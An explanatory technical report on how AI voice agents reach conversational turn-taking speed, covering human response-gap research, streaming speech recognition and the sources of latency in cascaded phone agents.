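# Real-Time Turn-Taking in AI Voice Agents: How Live Calls Became Possible, and What Follows for Misuse Forecasts and Monitoring

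## How fast do people take turns, and what must a machine match?

Turn-taking is how speakers in a conversation pass the right to speak back and forth. A voice agent is an AI system that holds a spoken conversation and may also use tools, such as a booking system. On a live call, it has to listen, choose a reply and start speaking in about the time a person would take. This speed is usually measured by the response gap, the time from the end of one speaker's turn to the start of the other's reply. The gap is negative if the turns overlap.

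Timing matters most in automated calls that improvise. A recorded call plays the same message to whoever picks up, so it has no turns to manage. A scripted phone menu waits for a key press or one of a few expected words, and callers tolerate its pauses because they know it is a machine. In an improvised call, the person on the other end can ask anything, change their mind or interrupt mid-sentence, and the system has to produce a new reply promptly.

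Google's Duplex, announced in May 2018, improvised on real phone calls, within narrow limits. In *Google Duplex*, two of the company's engineers, Leviathan and Matias (2018), described a system that could book a restaurant table, make a hair appointment or ask a shop about its holiday hours. They limited it to "closed domains", subjects narrow enough to explore extensively, and wrote that it "cannot carry out general conversations". Google trained the system's neural network on anonymized phone conversations, separately for each task. Experienced operators then supervised its live calls in each new domain until the quality was good enough. Even booking calls can include ambiguous phrases, such as "OK for 4", which can mean four o'clock or four people. When the system detected that it could not finish a task, it signalled to a human operator.

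Duplex used a speech recogniser to turn the incoming sound into text, a small task-trained network to choose a reply based on that text and the context of the call, and a synthesiser to read the reply aloud. Engineers call this design a cascade. Later cascades use a general text language model instead of the small network. The main alternative is a speech-to-speech model, a single model that takes in audio and produces audio.

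The Duplex team also found that callers want faster replies to some remarks than to others. After a simple "hello?" people expect an instant answer, so the system switched to faster, less reliable recognition, or skipped its main network and gave a more hesitant reply. These shortcuts brought the response time below 100 milliseconds (ms). After a complex sentence, the team sometimes added delay because it made the conversation feel more natural. Leviathan and Matias's account shows that a machine could already answer at human speed in 2018 when the reply needed little processing, but it gives no average gap, so it does not show how fast Duplex was overall.

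### The 200-millisecond gap

The most familiar figure for human speed is an average gap of 208 ms between a yes-or-no question and its response. It comes from a study of ten languages, *Universals and cultural variation in turn taking in conversation* (Stivers, Enfield and colleagues, 2009), as summarized in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* (Horton and Singleton, 2022). Ten researchers filmed ordinary conversation at sites on five continents, and each picked out 350 question-and-response sequences, according to Scientific American's *Universal Social Rules Underlie Languages*.

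The averages for individual languages range from almost zero to nearly half a second. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) lists them as follows.

| Language | Average response gap (ms) |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 |
| Tzeltal (Mexico) | 67 |
| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 71 |
| Dutch | 108 |
| Korean | 182 |
| English | 236 |
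| Italian | 309 |
| Lao | 419 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (Namibia) | 423 |
| Danish | 468 |

The same factors sped up or slowed down responses everywhere. People confirmed faster than they disconfirmed. They responded faster when they also nodded, shook their head or squinted, and when the questioner was looking at them. Levinson and Torreira report that transitions are quicker on the phone than face to face, even though callers cannot see each other's gaze or nods.

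The 200 ms figure is a mean. The most common gap in the study was 0 ms and the median was 100 ms, according to a passage quoted in Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets*. *Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that put the average at 59 ms. *Expanded transition spaces* reports a much longer average gap between question and answer, 750 ms over 62 pairs, among speakers of Garrwa, an Australian language.

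The kind of talk also matters, perhaps more than the language. Levinson and Torreira cite a set of phone calls in which people arranged travel, about the closest this literature comes to what a booking agent does. The typical gap was 380 ms in English, 363 ms in German and 389 ms in Japanese, compared with 7 ms for Japanese in the film recordings. Part of that difference presumably arises because the travel figures are geometric means, which cannot include zero or negative numbers and so probably leave out overlaps. Still, 380 ms is a better benchmark than 200 ms for judging whether an agent sounds slow while booking a flight.

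### Planning a reply before the other person has finished

A gap of 200 ms is shorter than the time people need to produce a word. In laboratory experiments, a person takes about 600 ms from seeing a picture to starting to name it. Levinson and Torreira roughly divide this into 175 ms to settle on the concept, 75 to find the word, 80 to retrieve its sounds, 125 to divide it into syllables and 145 to prepare the mouth movements. Three words take about 900 ms, and a sentence describing a simple scene takes about 1,500.

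Waiting for silence and then reacting can explain only a minority of replies in conversation. The linguists Heldner and Edlund raised the possibility that people take turns this way, since 41 to 45% of the transitions they measured in Dutch, English and Swedish were longer than 200 ms. Levinson and Torreira argue that reacting to silence takes longer than that. Speech contains brief silences inside consonants such as "p" and "t", so a listener needs about 200 ms of quiet to recognize a pause. Choosing between even two ready-made replies takes another 350 ms, for a total of at least 550 ms, but 70 to 82% of the replies in the same recordings came within 500 ms.

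In Levinson and Torreira's model, listeners overlap the two jobs. They work out early what the speaker is doing (asking, offering, complaining), start preparing a reply and hold it back until they hear cues that the turn is ending, such as a closing melody, a drawn-out last syllable or a finished clause. Quiz experiments support the early-planning part of this model. Bögels, Magyari and Levinson asked people questions in which the decisive clue, "007", came either early or late in the sentence. Meyer (2023) reports in *Timing in Conversation* that people answered about 300 ms sooner when the clue came early. Recordings of their brain activity suggested that they had begun planning before the question ended.

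Meyer broadly accepts the model but adds limits that make human timing look slightly less impressive. Even with the early clue, the quiz players took 650 ms to answer, over twice the usual gap in conversation. People do not always plan as early as they could, perhaps because holding a finished sentence in mind is tiring. They often start with something easy like "Well…" and work out the rest as they go, which leads to stumbles later. In German conversations that Meyer and two colleagues analysed, 24% of the speech segments came from stretches where both people talked in parallel and so were not timing replies to each other. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* adds that naming pictures on cue is a poor match for conversation, and that many short gaps come just before a filler or an "mhm".

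A machine is also short of time. It has to recognise words, choose a reply and produce sound, though it doesn't need the 145 ms that a person takes to ready the tongue. If it begins only once it is sure that the caller has stopped, the delay includes both the time spent making sure and the time spent on all those steps. Like a person, it can shorten the silence by starting early or by opening with something quick to produce, as Duplex did with "hmm" where a person might say "Well…".

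### Talking at the same time

A two-way radio lets a person either speak or listen, so its users say "over". Engineers call such a channel, or a voice agent with the same limit, half-duplex. A full-duplex agent can listen and speak at once, as people on the telephone do. (Google's product name is no guide here.)

Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 American phone conversations, about 38 hours of talk. Both people were speaking at once only 3.8% of the time, but 30% of the changes of speaker involved some overlap, typically around a fifth of a second. A system that cannot hear while it speaks will therefore repeatedly miss the start or end of the other person's turn.

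Most of these overlaps were harmless. In a sample of 200, 73% involved a backchannel or a short word of agreement. A backchannel is a brief sign of listening, such as "mhm", that does not claim the turn. Barge-in, when a caller interrupts the agent, usually does claim it. The agent should keep talking after "mhm" and stop after "no, wait", but the two may sound much alike in the first few tens of milliseconds. This is part of why end-of-turn detection, or deciding whether a speaker has finished or only paused, is difficult.

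### What a long silence sounds like

People read meaning into late replies. Felicia Roberts and Alexander Francis, linguists at Purdue University, recorded exchanges in which one speaker asked a favour and the other answered "sure", then varied only the pause before the "sure". According to Scientific American, students rated the person answering as less willing once the pause reached about 500 ms. Roberts and other colleagues later found the same tendency with Italian and Japanese listeners.

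Real conversations support the listeners' judgments. Levinson and Torreira report that a plain yes becomes less likely once a gap passes 300 ms, and that gaps of 700 ms or more are associated with refusals and other unwelcome answers. In one recorded phone call, a man asks whether somebody will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds, and answers his own question with "Probably not."

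The effect of a pause also depends on who is listening. *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends* has its main finding in its title, and an agent that phones a shop or a private person is nearly always a stranger. On the phone, a listener may also blame a pause on a bad line, and Leviathan and Matias list "can you hear me?" among the routine exchanges that Duplex had to handle. In these experiments, though, people were judging other people. Someone who knows that the voice belongs to a machine may blame a pause on slow computing and think no worse of the answer, but someone who takes the agent for a human will not make that allowance.

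### What the telephone line adds

The line itself takes time to carry a voice. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives planning figures for this delay in *One-way transmission time* (2003), which it still lists as in force. If the delay from one person's mouth to the other's ear stays below 150 ms, most uses will have "essentially transparent interactivity", though some highly interactive uses can suffer even below 100 ms. The ITU advises network planners not to exceed 400 ms.

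It is easy to misread the 150 ms as a target for an agent's response gap. The ITU figure covers one direction of travel and no thinking. The caller's last word has to reach the agent and the agent's first word has to come back, so the caller hears

response gap heard = delay to the agent + agent's own response time + delay back to the caller.

The ITU allows 80 to 110 ms of one-way delay for a mobile network and 260 ms for a hop through a high-altitude satellite. Optical fibre adds 5 ms for every 1,000 kilometres. If a mobile call has a plausible delay of 100 ms each way, an agent that takes 500 ms to reply by its own clock leaves the caller waiting 700 ms, the point at which people start to interpret silence as a no. For the caller to hear a reply after 380 ms, the typical gap in the English travel calls, the agent would have to start replying within 180 ms. A human on the same connection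 has the same 200 ms delay, so mobile callers are presumably used to somewhat slower replies than the conversation studies record.

### A band of delays

Writers on AI use "capability threshold" in two senses. In the everyday sense, it is a level of ability at which a new use becomes practical, such as replying quickly enough that a stranger stays on the line and talks to the agent. In AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities, it is a level that triggers set safeguards. Turn-taking speed is a threshold in the everyday sense, so crossing it doesn't oblige anyone to act.

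Even there, the target is better described as a range than a single cutoff. At the fast end, extra speed stops helping. Heldner found that listeners do not perceive gaps or overlaps shorter than 120 ms, and the Duplex team sometimes slowed their system down on purpose. Delays become more disruptive from about 300 ms, and by 700 ms listeners are likely to read meaning into a pause. The evidence does not identify a single point in between where conversation breaks down. The limits of the range also vary with the language, the purpose of the conversation, the connection and how well the two parties know each other.

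An average response time can also hide long delays. An agent that usually replies in 400 ms but takes two seconds on one question in ten would sound normal for most of the call. The long silences would tend to follow hard questions, when a person is most likely to suspect evasion.

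## How can speech be recognised while it is still being spoken?

To answer within a few hundred milliseconds, an agent needs most of the caller's words before the caller stops talking. A streaming recogniser supplies them by processing audio as it arrives and outputting text a word or part of a word at a time.

Many speech recognisers are suited only to finished recordings. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, processes audio in fixed 30-second windows and pads anything shorter with silence. Its encoder, the part of the network that turns sound into numerical features, uses the audio both before and after each moment. This helps with recordings because a later sound often makes clear what an earlier one was, but on a live call the later sound hasn't happened yet.

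One workaround is to run such a model repeatedly on short stretches of audio while the caller speaks. Because the model learned from complete recordings, its accuracy tends to suffer as the delay shrinks (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2026, *Voxtral Realtime*). Noroozi, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), at the chipmaker NVIDIA, measured this loss in *Stateful Conformer with Cache-based Inference for Streaming Automatic Speech Recognition*. They used word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. On a set of difficult audiobook passages, the model they tested had an error rate of 5.0% with the whole recording available and 11.3% with overlapping pieces and an average delay of two seconds. The overlaps also meant processing the same audio several times.

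### Frames, look-ahead and memory

A natively streaming recogniser processes sound in small steps. Software first converts the audio into a spectrogram, which records the sound's energy at each frequency, typically with one slice every 10 ms. The network's first layers merge these slices into frames, which cover 80 ms each in several current models. For each frame, the encoder then computes a set of numbers that describe the sound in its context.

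The encoder can use past context with little extra computation because it stores its intermediate results for earlier frames and reuses them, so each frame passes through the network only once. NVIDIA's Nemotron Speech, a streaming model from 2026, keeps 70 past frames, or 5.6 seconds of audio.

An encoder that uses future audio has to wait for it, and the wait can add up across layers. Noroozi and colleagues give the example of a 17-layer network with 40 ms frames in which every layer looks two frames ahead. Each layer depends on the one below, so the total wait is 17 × 2 × 40 = 1,360 ms. Their design groups frames into chunks. Frames in a chunk can use each other and earlier frames but nothing after the chunk, so the wait no longer grows with the number of layers. Users of Nemotron can choose a chunk of 1, 2, 7 or 14 frames, from 80 ms to 1.12 seconds, without retraining the model.

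### A word piece or a blank

The encoder produces a result every 80 ms, but people do not speak words at that fixed rate. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2012) introduced the transducer, often written RNN-T, to handle this mismatch. At each 80 ms frame, the model outputs either a token (a word or piece of a word) or a "blank", meaning nothing. It stays on the same frame and chooses again after a token, and moves to the next frame after a blank.

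Two networks feed each choice. The encoder gives every possible output k a score f for frame t. A prediction network, which works like a small language model, gives k a score g based on the u tokens already output. After "credit", for example, it might favour "card". The transducer adds the scores and converts them into probabilities:

Pr(k | t, u) = exp(f + g) ÷ (the sum of exp(f + g) over all possible outputs).

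Graves's encoder processed each recording both forwards and backwards, so it could not run live. NVIDIA's streaming models keep the transducer but pair it with the cached, chunked encoder.

Training needs only the audio and its transcript, with no labels for which frame each word belongs to. Many alignments (sequences of tokens and blanks) give the same text once the blanks are gone. The probability of a transcript y for audio x is the sum over all of them:

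Pr(y | x) = Σ Pr(a | x), for every alignment a that leaves y when its blanks are removed.

This example uses three frames and the word "okay", split into the tokens "o" and "kay". The model might give these probabilities, which are invented and assume no other tokens are possible.

| Already output | Next output | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | "o" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
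| nothing | blank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "o" | "kay" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "o" | blank | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "okay" | blank | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Six alignments produce "okay". Each frame ends with a blank, which the next table leaves out, along with factors of 1.

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o, kay | – | – | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.020 |
| o | kay | – | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036 |
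| o | – | kay | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.072 |
| – | o, kay | – | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.080 |
| – | o | kay | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.160 |
| – | – | o, kay | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.100 |

The total is 0.468. Listing alignments soon becomes impossible: ten seconds of speech with 125 frames and 30 tokens has more than 10³¹ of them. Graves's method instead fills in a grid, where A(t, u) is the probability of having output the first u tokens by frame t:

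A(t, u) = A(t−1, u) × Pr(blank at t−1, u) + A(t, u−1) × Pr(next token at t, u−1).

In the example, A(2, 2) is 0.136 and A(3, 1) is 0.664, so A(3, 2) = 0.136 × 1 + 0.664 × 0.5 = 0.468, the same answer. The ten-second case needs fewer than 4,000 grid cells. Training adjusts the networks to raise the total probability of the correct transcript. On a live call, the simplest procedure is to take the most likely output at each step.

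A transducer's training objective does not penalise late output, so the model can learn to delay words until it has received more audio. FastEmit counters this by adding a term to the objective that favours early output.

Some newer models replace the transducer with a language model that outputs one token per 80 ms frame, outputting a padding symbol until a set delay has passed. Voxtral Realtime, from the French company Mistral, works this way, as do the two models that the French laboratory Kyutai (2025) released that June.

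### How much accuracy a short delay costs

On the same audiobook passages, the 2023 NVIDIA transducer had an error rate of 9.5% with no look-ahead, 7.8% with an average delay of 240 ms and 6.3% with 1,360 ms. Newer models lose less accuracy when the delay is short. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Speech ASR* lists an average error rate of 8.5% with 80 ms chunks, 7.8% with 160 ms and 7.2% with either 560 ms or 1.12 seconds. The average covers eight English test sets, including audiobooks, meetings, talks and company earnings calls. An earlier NVIDIA streaming model averaged 11.7% on the same sets with 80 ms and 11.3% with 1.12 seconds, according to *Enabling Streaming User Transcription in Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Models* (2026). Nemotron is more accurate at its shortest delay than the earlier model was at its longest. Size and data probably explain much of the gain. Nemotron has 600 million parameters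 and learned from 285,000 hours of audio, while the 2023 paper's models had about 114 million parameters and learned from at most 26,000 hours.

Those eight sets come from the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison of recognisers. In *Open ASR Leaderboard*, its organisers, Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), criticise evaluation in the field for being dominated by short English clips. Liu and colleagues ran several models on ten English sets, including two of phone conversations (Switchboard and CallHome) and one of speech with background noise (CHiME-4). The table gives word error rates in per cent.

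| Model | Delay (ms) | Average of ten sets | Clean audiobooks | Switchboard | CallHome | CHiME-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | whole recording | 8.4 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 10.9 |
| Voxtral Realtime | 240 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 13.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Voxtral Realtime | 480 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| Voxtral Realtime | 960 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| Nemotron Speech | 560 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 13.8 | 17.3 | 18.6 |
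| Kyutai, 1 billion parameters | 500 | 12.3 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 16.6 | 28.8 |
| Kyutai, 2.6 billion parameters | 2,500 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 16.8 |

These are a developer's tests of its own model against rivals, but they show that a model working with a half-second delay now loses little accuracy compared with Whisper given the whole recording. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports a similar result for another system, whose error rate on the company's internal English recordings was 13.4% at a 400 ms delay and 11.8% without streaming.

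A fixed delay also wastes time, since most words need no extra wait. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *X2Streaming-ASR*, trained a model to choose at every 80 ms step between waiting and outputting text, with a reward that puts accuracy before speed. On Mandarin sentences, the model got 7.5% of characters wrong when forced to output each one as soon as it had been spoken. Forced waits of 80, 240 and 640 ms cut the error rate to 3.5%, 2.0% and 1.6%. When the model chose its own timing, the error rate was 1.5% and the average wait was only 32 ms, though one character in twenty took 320 ms or longer.

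### Lag and second thoughts

The lag a user experiences differs from the model's chunk size. Lin and colleagues measured the time from the end of each word or character to its appearance in the output, and most of the other open-source streaming models they tested averaged 400 to 740 ms. The last words of a turn matter most to an agent, and commercial services can be slow with those too. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, streamed speech to eleven systems in October and November 2026 and found median waits of 313 to 760 ms between the end of the audio and the final text. They call these timings indicative because they measured them from a single machine. Even so, an agent that waited for the slowest service's final text would exceed 700 ms, the gap people associate with a refusal, before it began to choose a reply.

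Many recognisers therefore also output a partial transcript, a provisional text that they may change as more sound comes in. *Earlybird* (Mahendrakar, 2026) went further than most. It trained a small model on audio that stopped at random points, often mid-word, and the model learned to output in full every word due by then. On clean audiobooks, the median word appeared correctly 90 ms before the speaker finished it. With Moonshine Tiny, the model Mahendrakar started from, it appeared 270 ms after the end of the word, and with Whisper, re-run every 0.48 seconds on all the audio so far, 90 ms after. These figures exclude computing time, which makes the re-run Whisper in particular look faster than it would be in use.

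Recognising speech this quickly means that the text keeps changing. Earlybird retracted 1.3 words for every word spoken on clean audiobooks, and two to six on noisy or spontaneous speech. The re-run Whisper retracted 0.4. An agent can start a search or draft a reply based on provisional words if it can discard the work, but it should not transfer money based on them. Confidence scores help show which provisional words are likely to be right. When Earlybird gave an unfinished word a confidence of at least 0.9, the word was right 91 to 96% of the time.

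### On the phone

Recognisers with error rates of about 2% on clean audiobooks have rates of 11 to 17% on the recorded phone calls in Switchboard and CallHome, as the table shows. This is partly because people on the phone mumble, restart sentences and speak over each other. Phone lines also lose some of the sound. Traditional phone audio has 8,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 4,000 hertz, including much of what separates "s" from "f". Nemotron takes 16,000 samples per second, so a phone system has to convert the signal first, but conversion cannot restore the lost sound.

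Speech recognition is particularly error-prone at the start of each turn. Many agents clear the recogniser's memory between turns, because long silences and backchannels would otherwise fill it. Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf (2026), in *Beyond Fresh Starts*, found that when the memory was cleared this way, Nemotron got about a third of first words wrong on both phone collections, against 11 to 14% of words overall. Restoring the memory from the caller's last substantial turn cut first-word errors on CallHome from 32% to 28%. Answers often begin with "yes" or "no", so first-word errors probably matter more than their small share of the words suggests.

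Noise causes more recognition errors than the phone line, and look-ahead helps most with noisy audio. When Liu and colleagues raised Voxtral's delay from 240 to 960 ms, errors fell by about a quarter on the noisy set but only a seventh on the Switchboard phone calls. Background voices are worse than a steady hum. With chatter 10 decibels quieter than the speaker, Earlybird's error rate reached 32%, compared with 9% for the re-run Whisper. In Mansoor and colleagues' test with a distant microphone and several people talking, all eleven systems had error rates of at least 39%.

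Accuracy also varies with who is calling. The same eleven systems got 49 to 62% of words wrong in Emirati Arabic, but the dialect has no standard spelling, so some of those errors may be legitimate variants. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), which covers more than 100 African accents of English, found that open-source recognisers did well on spontaneous speech but worse on noisy dialogue between non-native speakers. The software company Sierra built a test of phone audio from 250 calls in five languages. The callers followed scripts and used their own phones to speak to an AI banking agent, according to Sierra's *Dataset Card for μ-Bench*. Echavia, Satuluri and colleagues' *μ-Bench* reports that error rates for Mandarin were up to five times those for English, and that the most accurate of five commercial services was among the slowest.

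### Names and numbers

Word error rate counts a missed "uh" and a wrong digit in an account number equally. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 systems recovered the exact values in 300 workplace dictations. The system with the lowest word error rate, 4.3%, ranked twelfth on this test. The best system recovered 91.8% of the values, but it got every value right in only 68.7% of the recordings. Plain numbers, dates and amounts caused few problems, but the typical system recovered only 63% of email addresses and 55% of postal addresses. The recordings were careful readings, not phone calls, so results on live calls are probably worse.

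Recordings of real work support this. *Auto Review*, a 2025 analysis of calls made to verify patients' insurance benefits, found that people had to correct 10 to 13% of the names, reference numbers and group numbers that an AI system extracted. Similar-sounding names and background noise were among the main causes.

Unlike a transcription service, a voice agent can ask the caller to repeat something. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), voice agents collected single items from callers over several turns. They got 47% of phone numbers right in all three attempts, but only 3% of invented names and 2% of medications. On tasks with several items, checking each one along the way and retrying raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. Agents succeeded about as often when callers mispronounced something, but the calls ran 26 seconds longer and included more requests to spell words out.

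## Where does the delay in a voice agent come from, and how was it cut?

On the phone, commercial voice agents still reply much more slowly than people do. In a test that ended in August 2026, a group called OpenBenchmarks phoned agents on five platforms, recorded the calls and timed the silence between the caller's last sound and the agent's first. The platforms' median waits ranged from 1,296 to 1,740 ms, according to Telnyx's *Voice AI Agents Compared on Latency*. Telnyx sells the fastest of the five, but Karpushin, in *Voice AI Phone Agents*, cites the same range and says OpenBenchmarks' operators are anonymous. Even the shortest median was more than three times the 380 ms typical of English speakers arranging travel by phone.

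### Adding up the wait

The delay in a cascade has five main parts: waiting to be sure that the caller has finished, completing the transcript, getting the first words of a reply from the language model, turning them into sound, and sending the audio across the phone line and the networks between the agent's components.

A listener at the caller's end can time only the total delay, as Nygate notes in *Mouth-to-Ear Response Latency for Conversational Voice Systems* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Figures for the separate parts therefore come from sellers' targets and from tests without a phone line. Twilio, which connects software to the phone network, gives targets in *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025). Karpushin, who works for a software consultancy, timed each stage in three agents. The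 example below uses round numbers close to theirs.

| Part of the wait | Example (ms) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making sure the caller has finished | 500 | Usual default for a silence timer, according to Twilio |
| Completing the transcript | 100 | Illustrative; Karpushin measured 49 to 307 |
| First words from the language model | 350 | Twilio's target is 375; Karpushin measured 45 to 476 |
| First synthesised audio | 150 | Twilio's target is 100; Karpushin measured 112 to 134 |
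| Phone line and networks | 150 | Illustrative |
| Total | 1,250 | |

The total is close to Twilio's target of 1,115 ms for a newly launched agent, and slightly below the fastest median in the phone test. In that test, OpenBenchmarks set the silence timer to 100 ms on the three platforms that allowed it, including Retell, where the default was one second, and Vapi, where it was 400 ms. Agents on the default settings presumably keep callers waiting longer.

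Sellers advertise shorter delays mainly because they time less of the process. ElevenLabs advertises about 75 ms, but only for its speech synthesis model. Its default agent took a median of 1,424 ms on the phone. The delays in the platforms' logs of the test calls were also about 490 ms too low, because the logs recorded when the system produced a reply and left out the time it took to reach the caller.

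Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues found that such logs can miss a difference between two systems (*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, 2026). They played recorded lines from a truck operator to agents negotiating freight rates, without a phone network. Two of the agents were cascades with the same recogniser, language model and voice, one built with the open-source framework Pipecat and the other with LiveKit, also open source. Their logs gave median delays of 2,371 and 2,417 ms, but the listener waited 2,616 ms for Pipecat and 3,090 ms for LiveKit. Most of the difference arose because LiveKit sent the audio to a cloud server and back, while Pipecat ran on the same computer as the test.

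The third agent used GPT-Live, a speech-to-speech model from OpenAI. OpenAI publishes a delay of about 800 ms for the model, and the model's own timestamps matched that, but the listener waited 2,445 ms. About 1,370 ms of the wait passed in the network and inside OpenAI's service.

### Streaming each stage into the next

The simplest cascade finishes each stage before it starts the next. In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, a Salesforce tutorial, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimate that this takes 1,600 ms: 400 to recognize the speech, 800 to write the whole reply and 400 to generate all of its audio.

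If each stage streams its output, the caller waits only for the start of the reply. The language model passes on its first sentence while it writes the second, and the synthesiser plays the first sounds while it produces the rest. Qiu and colleagues put the streamed total at 400 + 300 + 200 = 900 ms. With their unstreamed times for the language model and the voice, the agent in the worked example would take 500 + 100 + 800 + 400 + 150 = 1,950 ms, so streaming those two stages removes 700 ms.

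They also built the agent and reported 755 ms to the first audio, made up of 296 ms for the language model's first token, 143 ms to complete a sentence and 316 ms for synthesis. That figure leaves out the 700 ms of silence the agent waits for before it starts on a reply, so a caller would wait about 1.5 seconds, plus any delay on the line.

The 143 ms comes from a sentence buffer, which holds back the language model's words until it detects the end of a sentence, without mistaking the full stop in "Dr." for one. LiveKit's *Benchmarks* times language models to their first complete sentence because a model can produce its first token quickly and still take a while to finish the sentence. A synthesiser that can start from the first few words avoids most of this wait, but it has to set the intonation before the rest of the sentence arrives. Twilio's targets assume this early start and count only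 the time to the first token.

### Starting a reply that the caller may never hear

Even with streaming, an agent must wait to confirm that the caller has finished. Many agents use this time to draft a reply, which they discard if the caller keeps talking. Engineers call this speculative generation.

*Voice-Light* (2026) describes a cascade that can begin drafting a reply after 80 ms of likely silence. It holds back the draft's text and audio until the final transcript is ready. It keeps the draft if the recogniser has changed only capitals, punctuation, spaces or apostrophes, and cancels it if any word has changed.

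With drafting, the wait and the work overlap, so the longer of the two sets the pace:

response gap = the longer of (end-of-turn wait) and (transcript + first words + first audio) + line and network delay.

In the example, the work takes 100 + 350 + 150 = 600 ms, longer than the 500 ms wait, so the gap is 600 + 150 = 750 ms instead of 1,250 ms. Once the work overlaps with the wait, cutting the timer to 300 ms would save nothing more, but a language model that was 100 ms faster would save the full 100 ms.

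Karpushin found the opposite case, where the wait was the longer of the two. On LiveKit's default settings, which start the language model early, moving an agent from Helsinki to Oregon, closer to the AI services it used, changed the median gap only from 1,041 to 1,040 ms. The faster network didn't help because the agent still had to wait out the pause. After Karpushin's team shortened the pause, the same agent took 1,114 ms in Helsinki and 971 ms in Oregon. The tests were small, with 5 to 21 turns per configuration, and used synthetic English callers and no phone line.

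Speech recognition also overlaps with end-of-turn detection, so it often adds nothing to the wait. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' tests, the recogniser finished before the end-of-turn detector in over 99% of replies from both cascades.

In its guide, Twilio tells builders to discard a draft by clearing the outgoing audio, stopping the language model, canceling any open tool requests and removing the abandoned reply from the conversation history. Otherwise the model may later refer to something the caller never heard. The operator also pays for discarded drafts.

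### Faster parts and shorter distances

A language model has to process its whole prompt before it writes its first word. On a phone call, the prompt contains the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and the conversation so far, and most of this stays the same from turn to turn. Servers can store the intermediate results for the unchanged opening and process only the new words. A change near the start of the prompt invalidates the stored results for everything after it, so builders put anything that changes, such as the current time, near the end. The phone tests do not separately measure how much time reusing stored results saves.

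Choosing a smaller language model can save more time, but it can also make the agent less accurate. Karpushin tried two models on ElevenLabs' agent platform with the same speech recogniser and voice. The small Qwen3-4B produced its first token in 45 ms, compared with 476 ms for GPT-4.1 mini. When asked to repeat the confirmation code "A seven B four two Q", GPT-4.1 mini got it right all seven times and Qwen3-4B got it wrong every time.

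Newer models may ease this trade-off. Blake reports in *Retell AI Reaches 100M Calls Monthly on OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna delivered its first sentence in a median of 497 ms in October 2026 benchmarks. That is within the limit of about 500 ms that *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets for the language model if the reply is to start within a second.

Distance matters because audio and text cross networks at least ten times per reply, by Twilio's count, including two crossings over the public phone network or internet. Twilio recommends putting the recogniser, the synthesiser and the software that coordinates them in one place, close to where calls enter its network. The phone network accounts for a fairly small share of the delay. A separate test that Telnyx cites found a median round trip of 71 to 94 ms on three carriers, compared with 1.3 seconds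 or more for a whole turn.

### The slowest reply in twenty

An average can hide long delays, so engineers also report the 95th percentile (p95), the time that one reply in twenty exceeds. If slow replies occur at random, a call with 20 agent turns has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one reply slower than the p95.

In the OpenBenchmarks phone test, the 95th-percentile delay (p95) ranged from 1,768 to 2,259 ms across five platforms. Telnyx had the lowest median, but ElevenLabs had the lowest p95, because its p95 was only 24% above its median, compared with 43% for Telnyx. According to Telnyx's guide, callers assume the line has dropped and start talking again after about two seconds. Three of the five platforms took longer than that on at least one reply in twenty.

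A mean can overstate the typical delay. When Qiu and colleagues ran their own language model, the median time to its first token was 337 ms, but the mean was 1,141 ms because the first request after the server started took over four seconds.

Some changes that shorten the median delay also make the slowest replies slower. An end-of-turn detector that uses a trained model can trigger a reply quickly when it is confident that the caller has finished, but when it wrongly predicts that the caller will continue, the agent waits until a backup timer runs out. In Popoca Moran and colleagues' tests, LiveKit's detector made this mistake in 31% of replies. In those replies, the end-of-turn decision alone took about 2.5 seconds, compared with the usual 0.6. Twilio's guide describes the same pattern as a sudden jump in delay among the slowest replies, at about the length of the timer.

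Delay also has causes unrelated to the conversation. Karpushin's team found that ElevenLabs' default settings included a backup language model, which in one test delivered a duplicate answer 3.26 seconds late. Busy servers also cause delays, and Twilio suggests dedicated hardware for speech recognition and synthesis because an agent can't easily hide a delay in its speech.

### Tool calls reopen the gap

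An agent that books a table or checks a price usually needs two passes through the language model, one to choose the tool and another to put the tool's result into words. If the tool takes 300 ms, the delay in the worked example grows from 1,250 to 1,900 ms, which includes 350 ms for the extra pass. If the tool takes two seconds, the caller waits 3.6 seconds. The web search service that *Voice-Light* used took 234 to 408 ms on several calls and about two seconds on others.

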